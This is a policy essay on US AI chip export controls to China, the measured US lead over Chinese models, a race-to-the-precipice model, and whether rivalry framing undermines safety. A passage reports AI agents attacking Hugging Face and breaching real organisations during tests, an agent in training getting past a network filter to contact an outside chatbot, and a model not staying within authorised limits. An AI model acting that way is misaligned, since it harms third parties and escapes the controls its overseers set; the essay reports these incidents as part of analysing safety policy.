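Jensen Huang's influence in Washington became a liability within a few weeks. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. China's Foreign Ministry denied the allegation, which remains unproven. On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, and he resigned on the 12th. He later testified that he had never believed she was a spy.

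Because Megaspeed was already under investigation, the story became about export policy. On 7 November the New York Times reported that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them, including some tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

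BIS issued its rule on rented computing on 16 November, four days after Huang resigned. The scandal may have affected the timing, but it probably did not cause the rule. BIS had long wanted power over remote access, and the rule is too complicated for anyone to have drafted it in the eighteen days after the first report. The scandal more plausibly explains why Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List a week later, after a year of taking no such step.

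The administration was divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly led the criticism of how Lutnick's department enforced the controls, while the White House publicly supported Lutnick. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) also reports that officials disagreed over how to regulate chip sales abroad and were preparing for a Chinese response. The administration announced the rule in the same week as Trump's trip to China for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The timing is evidence that the controls will last, because the administration could easily have delayed the rule until he returned. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new curbs would test the thaw between the two countries.

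Trump's statements support both sides. In a Fox News interview in Shenzhen, he said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China in "two years or three years", once the company had something better. He called the chips the United States had already allowed "semi-obsolete". Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reports that on 29 November, back in the United States, he said no when a reporter asked whether China should have access to Blackwell. Together, the answers amount to a policy of selling old chips and keeping new ones, which would hold China back by a few years at each step without ever closing the market.

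Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but it had reinstated him by the 23rd after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Lau and colleagues write that this added to the support in Congress for new restrictions.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 2027 they will control the committees that can demand documents and testimony, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration. This may make officials more careful even if Congress passes nothing, because anyone who signs a licence for 75,000 chips will expect to explain it under oath.

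Both parties treated chip exports to China as a national security issue when Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China but said the company had complied with the controls. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door to China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put security at risk for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither senator's opening statement, as reported, treated advanced AI itself as the danger.

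### Bills that would bind the president

Members of Congress have responded to presidential discretion by trying to write the controls into law. Their main proposals are:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act**, which would treat advanced chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China. Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Warren lead the effort in the Senate.
- **The Chip Security Act**, which would require location verification.
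- **The MATCH Act**, which would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026. In July, supporters tried to add three measures on China to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Senator Banks got his own, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate version (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). At the start of December, negotiators were still working on the final text.

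The defence bill suits this purpose because presidents rarely veto it. Congress passed ECRA as part of a defence bill in 2018. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass. He supports tighter controls, so his estimate may be optimistic, but the leaders of both parties in the House have said they want chip restrictions in the bill.

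The same method failed in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, was dropped from the final defence bill after Huang met Trump. BIS then put a weaker version into the January rule, under which exporters promise that sales to China will not delay American orders. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying the White House again in September 2026 to remove or soften the new provisions.

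Scandals can also fade before a bill becomes law. Observer compares the Nvidia affair with the 1987 scandal over a Toshiba subsidiary that had sold advanced machinery to the Soviet Union. The Senate voted to bar Toshiba's products from the United States for at least two years, but the law Congress passed in 1988 was milder. It banned imports from the subsidiary and mostly limited the parent company's penalty to the loss of government contracts.

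How firmly the AI OVERWATCH Act would bind a president depends on which draft passes. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times describes a ban on Blackwell sales for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a later draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. A permanent ban would be a real constraint, but a power for Congress to block individual licences would be much weaker if it worked as it does for arms sales. Congress can pass a resolution to stop an arms sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never overridden such a veto.

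A strict ban would also make it harder to use the controls in an agreement with China. A future president who wanted to offer chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

### The statute, the agency and the level of restriction

People disagree about durability partly because they mean different things by "the controls". The statute itself, ECRA, has survived every reversal intact, and none of the main bills would weaken it. The route to safety through law and tools relies on the statute, so the H20 and H200 decisions have done that route only limited damage.

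That route also needs a competent agency, and here the record is worse. The Business Times reports that both parties consider the export agency short of experts. The handling of Megaspeed suggests another weakness, since an agency that drops or transfers a case after hearing from a powerful company's lawyers would have trouble regulating that company's safety practices. The transfer may have been routine, as Commerce maintains. New laws would help only if Congress also paid for people to enforce them and the officials in charge were willing to do so.

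Frequent changes also make it harder to get other countries to cooperate. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and points out that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their own industries around it. A Dutch minister who has refused a sale to China at Washington's request will be less willing to do so again after seeing Nvidia get permission to sell there.

The level of restriction has been the least durable part of the controls. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the best Nvidia chip China could realistically hope to import legally went from the H20 to nothing comparable, back to the H20, and then to the H200. Using an American lead to make AI safer depends on this level, and companies can't plan a long period of testing around a lead that the president might trade away.

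### How rules justified by safety have fared

The Biden administration issued a chip export rule and an executive order on AI safety within two weeks of each other in October 2023, which allows a rough comparison. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The chip rule's thresholds stayed in place, and three months later his administration tightened the controls.

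The comparison favours the security framing, but the framing may not fully explain why the controls lasted. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, whereas BIS has to write a new rule. The reporting requirement also rested on a national security law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, yet it did not last. The AI Diffusion Rule had a security justification too, and was dropped within months. The surviving controls mostly burden China and a few companies that want to sell there. A safety rule for American developers could not have that advantage, even if it were presented as a security measure.

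Safety laws have done better where they had local support. California passed one in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Separately, more than two dozen House members from both parties had just formed an AI safety caucus. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate. If Congress passes a federal safety law in 2027, its survival under the next president will be a fairer test of whether safety policy lasts than the fate of an executive order.

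## Does a US lead in computing power buy time for safety?

Chip controls that last can make AI safer through an American lead only if four things follow from them:

1. Chinese developers get fewer advanced chips than they otherwise would.
2. Their models fall further behind American ones.
3. American companies and officials worry less that China will overtake them.
4. They use some of that room for caution.

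The evidence is best for the first step and weakest for the last.

### How large the lead is

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners also have good reason not to disclose clusters of restricted chips, so the true shares could be quite different.

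The gap between individual companies can be even wider. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models put the American advantage at between ten and a hundred times. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a forecast that Huawei's 2026 output will provide 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia's. That figure leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent.

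The lead in models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better than it. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. Under a stricter test, which required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. Open models are only a stand-in for Chinese ones, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, but the top open model in the data was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

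Epoch AI warns that the gap may be longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and American companies don't release everything they have. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. The analysis also notes that private tests may underrate Chinese models, because testers often rely on outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

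The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in one dangerous skill, hacking, in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

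AISI cautioned that these tests may not generalize to other capabilities. The tests also don't show whether open models will repeat the larger jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests that matching those jumps is hard. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. British and American government testers found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

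The lead may matter less for ordinary commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A lead of four to eight months fits most of these measurements, though it varies by task and outsiders can't see the companies' unreleased models.

### How much of the lead comes from the controls

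Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they run short of chips, so its claim alone is weak evidence. But its policy paper also cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who say scarce compute is a main constraint and blame the controls for it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

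Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese developers also lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need to compete. Some of the tenfold gap in spending would therefore exist even without export controls.

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips. Epoch AI examined three ways of doing so: inventing more efficient methods, copying other companies' methods, and distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Companies with more compute can run more experiments, so they probably have the advantage in inventing methods. Copying benefits both sides, because American researchers read Chinese papers too. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold.

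A rough calculation shows how a large lead in chips can become a small lead in models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year. If both sides benefit equally from that fall:

**Lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(4)**

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then match the leader's model about 20 months later. If distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the compute gap falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold and the lag falls to about eight months. Growth in the follower's own budget would shorten both lags. The eight-month estimate is close to the measured lag, but other combinations of assumptions would fit equally well.

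Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap further. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. It argues that the US lead is small because Chinese companies get around the controls, and that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. The November 2026 rule on rented computing could partly test this argument. If BIS enforces the rule and Chinese models are still about seven months behind at the end of 2027, either Chinese labs are keeping up mainly through distillation or chips matter less than Anthropic thinks.

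China's lag in models did not grow steadily after October 2022, although BIS tightened the controls several times. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much either. It thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and may widen as American companies open much larger data centres. The controls probably account for some of the present lead, but the data don't show how many months.

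### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple mathematical account of why a lead might make developers more careful. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The main variables are:

- **Capability**: how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety**: the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the team wins, this is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.
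- **Enmity**: how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Lead**: the capability of the best team minus that of the second-best.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity.

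Suppose that two teams can see each other's capabilities. The weaker team can let the leader win, which is worth the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). Or it can cut its own precautions until it overtakes the leader. To do that, its safety must be slightly below the leader's safety minus the lead, and its expected payoff is that same number. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without making the second option more attractive:

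**Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity** (with a maximum of 1)

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, a leader that tried to raise its safety to 0.3 would lose the race. The weaker team would get 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 by letting the leader win, but almost 0.2 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2 and winning. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8 before the weaker team has any reason to cut its own safety to win.

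The third row shows the effect of doubling enmity. A chip control that increased both the lead and enmity by 50% would leave the risk unchanged, so its value depends partly on how much hostility it causes in China.

Safety also depends on what the teams know. Of the three cases Armstrong and colleagues studied, the safest was the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, even though nobody can then respond to a lead. Teams that can see the race is close have a strong reason to cut precautions. AI companies publish their models and test scores, so the case with visible capabilities probably fits them best.

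The numbers have no units, so a lead of 0.4 does not correspond to any number of months. Teams also choose how safe to be only once, whereas real companies release a series of models and earn money from each. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need to be fairly safe before it is useful at all. That would give companies some reason to be careful even in a close race.

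The largest omission in the two-team version is rivalry among American companies. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4 on the index, and the best from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 156.6, 156.2 and 155.1. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The gaps among the American companies were within the margin of error and smaller than the gap between OpenAI and Moonshot.

Suppose a leading American company is 0.4 ahead of its Chinese rival, with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.05 ahead of another American company, with an enmity of only 0.1. Applied to each rival separately, the formula lets the leader choose a safety of 0.8 against the Chinese company but only 0.5 against the American one. The leader must therefore choose 0.5, and slowing China further would not raise that figure.

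Armstrong and colleagues calculated risks for more than two teams, though they gave all teams the same enmity. With visible capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 83 to 92 per cent. Export controls on China do not slow the other American companies.

### Amodei's case for slack

Amodei proposes legislation to deal with competition among American companies. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he told ChinaTalk that one law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but that nobody has similar authority over both the United States and China. If the two countries are level, he argued, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going. If the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems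 safe and still be in front.

Amodei saw chip controls as a way to widen the US lead over China without rushing AI development. American companies could also stay ahead by moving faster, but that would leave them less time to be careful. He expected some acceleration to be necessary anyway, and he admitted that the whole approach might fail.

Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important. Some people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to American performance at lower cost. Amodei told ChinaTalk that R1 was in line with a long-running fall in costs, and that companies respond to cheaper training by spending more on stronger models. If so, efficiency gains make each chip more valuable. In January 2026, he still included chip controls among his remedies, alongside safety research and transparency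 rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

He assumes a much larger lead than the four to eight months researchers have measured. A six-month delay would use up most or all of that measured lead. If the United States used a quarter of its lead, as in his example, it could delay for one or two months now, or three to six if Anthropic's hopes for tighter controls came true.

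If American companies paused, they might lose less of their lead than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers who rely on distillation need new American models to learn from. Without new releases, those developers could catch up with the last American model but would then have to move ahead with less compute. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up and do little to help it take the lead. The fear of being overtaken may therefore be stronger than the gap in months justifies.

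It is harder to test whether a longer lead would make politicians more willing to pass safety laws. Amodei accepted the objection to such laws that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. A longer lead should weaken that objection, but politicians can raise it however long the lead is, since no lead is certain to last. Still, some safety laws have passed while Chinese models were only months behind, including the transparency laws in California and New York that Anthropic supported and Amodei cites in *The Adolescence of Technology*. These laws require disclosure and take developers little time to follow, so they don't show whether legislators would accept a six-month delay.

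### Have companies used a lead for caution?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

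This is close to the reasoning in the race model, where a leader with a rival just behind it can't take precautions without risking its lead. It supports the idea that a lead makes caution easier, because Anthropic, a leading developer, now says openly that it may not stop without a lead. But the competitor could be OpenAI or Google. Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese company and still decide that its lead over other US companies was too small.

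Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some work later that year. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

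Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional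 safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The companies reportedly made these decisions because incidents and test results suggested that their systems were getting out of control. Neither company is reported to have said that it could stop because China was far enough behind, though a lead may have made the decisions easier. The August pauses were also short. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its open-ended pause later that month is better evidence that a company will stop when rivals are close behind.

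The clearest use of a lead for safety was Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic reports that one partner, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for such defenders to prepare. That time was short, since by late October Epoch AI had found that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering the flaws, but attackers can still use the results.

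Companies can also use a lead to develop AI faster. American companies are building data centres on a scale that, according to Epoch AI, exceeds the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Anthropic's policy paper describes a good scenario for 2028 in which US models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. The lead would normally shrink if American companies used part of it for longer testing. Anthropic warns in the paper that a neck-and-neck race discourages care, but doesn't say how many months of a larger lead it would give up.

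Even when China falls behind, companies still face pressure to keep going from investors, customers and one another. By September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for the industry to coordinate its pace, which suggests he did not expect a lead over China to produce enough caution on its own.

### How the answer changes with alignment difficulty

If alignment is easy, a few weeks of testing might be enough, and the present lead is already long enough for that. A longer lead would matter mainly for misuse and the balance of power.

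A lead helps safety most if alignment takes between a few months and two years of extra work. An American developer that paused for a year would probably fall behind with the present gap, but might stay ahead with the lead Anthropic hopes for. Amodei's case fits this range, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he is optimistic that research, safeguards and rules together can deal with the risk of AI systems acting against human wishes. But the developer would also need to know that its system was unsafe, and its American rivals would have to pause too.

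If alignment is very hard, even a careful leader will probably fail. The race model assumes that full precautions remove all the risk. If they instead gave only a one in four chance of success, and the chance at lower levels of safety were scaled down in proportion, the leader would choose the same precautions, because every payoff would shrink by the same factor. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 20 per cent in the original model, but only from 95 to 80 per cent in this version.

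## Does the rivalry framing feed the race?

A longer American lead does less for safety if the policies that produce it also make China more hostile. In the race model, an increase in enmity can cancel out an equal increase in the lead. Critics often say that the rivalry framing "feeds the race", but they may mean any of three effects:

- The controls make Chinese leaders feel threatened, so they push their own AI and chip programmes harder.
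- The language of a race makes American politicians less willing to regulate American companies.
- Calling the controls "AI safety" makes Chinese researchers suspicious of safety work in general.

Imposing export controls, talking about a race with China, and calling the controls a safety measure are separate choices. Washington could keep the controls without talking about a race, or drop them and still talk about one. Researchers could support the controls without calling them a safety measure.

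### How a defensive step becomes a threat

A security dilemma arises when one country does something to protect itself and a rival sees it as preparation for an attack. The rival then protects itself too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. Both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted a conflict.

Chip controls can easily start this cycle. BIS gave weapons and surveillance as its reasons, but exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any buyer in China, even a hospital. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the United States wants to hold back China's whole economy. If China responds by funding Huawei or restricting mineral exports, American officials can cite that as proof that they were right to worry.

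AI may make the dilemma worse than it was with older weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but can measure AI only roughly, so each side may misjudge who is ahead. Some of the analysts they cite fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so destroy its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Others expect countermeasures to work, or think espionage would quickly erase any advantage. Even a mistaken fear could be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act early in a crisis.

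If the controls had provoked an all-out Chinese effort, there should be signs of it after four years. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Chinese planning documents mostly support that conclusion. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work. The five-year plan of March 2026 includes only a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, which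 a state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

This evidence weakens the claim that the controls have set off a race to superintelligence, and supporters of the controls can also cite it in their favor. An expert at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. The chip shortage is part of what BIS intended, so the controls may have discouraged some of the racing that critics expected them to cause.

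Chinese ambitions could also grow. The chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have recently talked about AGI in public, emphasising long-term development and safety testing, according to CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A secret programme would also not appear in published plans.

Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, has described how American policy looks from Beijing. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026), she discussed a House committee report that accused China of buying and stealing its way to advanced AI. She wrote that, whether or not the evidence fully supports the accusations, Washington increasingly treats technological competition as a matter of national security and less as one of innovation. Twelve days later, just before President Trump's visit to Beijing,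 she argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) that leaders who saw AI only as a contest could miss one of the few areas still open to cooperation. Her articles are good evidence of what a well-placed Chinese scholar wants to tell foreigners, but not of what Chinese leaders think in private.

Chinese officials have reacted most visibly in trade. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after BIS issued its rule on rented computing in November 2026. Earlier that year, the Trivium China Podcast discussed reported talks about export controls between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. These controls could change how Chinese companies release model weights, and would resemble those the United States tried in the AI Diffusion Rule. But the podcast lists security risks and the competitiveness of Chinese models among Beijing's concerns, so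 the government may have reasons other than retaliation for considering them.

### What race language does to American policy

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. They accepted that the language reflected some real changes, such as competition for researchers and China's ambitious national goals. In a 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

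*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the core of this critique. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly among American companies. The close capability scores of the leading American companies in May 2026 fit this description.

American companies have often cited China when they faced regulation. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting uses such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's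 AI Action Plan. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that OpenAI used the same argument against rules on copyrighted material, which have little to do with national defence.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator who both told the same hearing that America must beat China. It argues that this shared assumption limits debate to regulations that would not slow American companies.

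It is harder to show that race language changed the outcome. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the bill's opponents also had objections unrelated to China. The companies' financial interest also doesn't make their warnings false. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it matters who builds advanced AI first, but argues that safety rules would have a negligible effect on the race and might even help the United States. If that is right, politicians who want the United States to win can still support safety rules.

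Ending the chip controls would probably not end the race framing, because people who disagree about the controls use it too. The Biden administration said the United States had to beat China and restricted chip exports for that reason. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, also wanted to beat China but preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Nvidia argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

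That language can also make an interest in safety look like help for the enemy. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists to a discussion of AI regulation in 2026, the head of the American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. This is another example of the security dilemma, because an offer to talk about safety was taken as a trick to slow America down. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai described a similar problem in China, saying that the American AI Action Plan's opening announcement of a race for global dominance made it very hard for people there to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer got this remark from an American who was present, so it is second-hand, but it describes a plausible way for American language to weaken the people in China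 who most want caution.

### Did the rivalry come first?

Defenders of the controls reply that the controls did not start the contest. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, five years before BIS restricted the chips. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a commission that advises Congress on China that Beijing had used both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and pressure to bring AI researchers to China. He added that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. The recruitment is better evidence that the rivalry came first, since Thousand Talents dates from 2008. The smuggling can't show this, because nobody needed to smuggle the chips before the United States controlled them.

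But a country can want a strong AI industry without racing to superintelligence. Lohn himself calls China's incentives "mixed", because Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips while trying to acquire the technology in other ways. The early evidence shows that China wanted to catch up and lead in AI, but not that its leaders would have given up safety to get there first.

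Defenders also doubt that China would respond to American restraint with restraint of its own. When the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them and continued to support its own chip industry. This is some evidence for the defenders' view, but Chinese leaders had little reason to see the sales as restraint, because the United States had offered the chips in return for money and trade concessions and still withheld Blackwell.

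The two governments have agreed to mutual restraint at least once. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that at their October 2025 summit in South Korea, the United States agreed to pause the expansion of its export control list while China paused its newest limits on rare earths for a year. Each had threatened something the other needed, so the deal shows that they can bargain but not that they trust each other. It did not limit how fast either country developed AI. Nobody knows whether China would match such a limit, because the United States has not offered one.

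Some safety measures would be worth taking even if China did not match them. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others. If alignment is hard, an American company that releases a system it can't control endangers Americans whatever China does, so proper testing is in America's interest. If alignment is easy, delaying a release to test it provides less protection, and the fear of falling behind deserves more weight.

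### Should anyone call the controls "AI safety"?

Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote a post titled "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to Silicon Ranch's published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she argues that Americans who merge the two subjects damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who share their work on export controls with Chinese colleagues, or assume that those colleagues support the controls. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research. To explain, she quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

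Qian argues in *Bridge or Border* that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China will leave the world less able to withstand shared threats. A Chinese researcher who thinks "AI safety" includes keeping chips from China may feel that joining a safety project means taking the American side.

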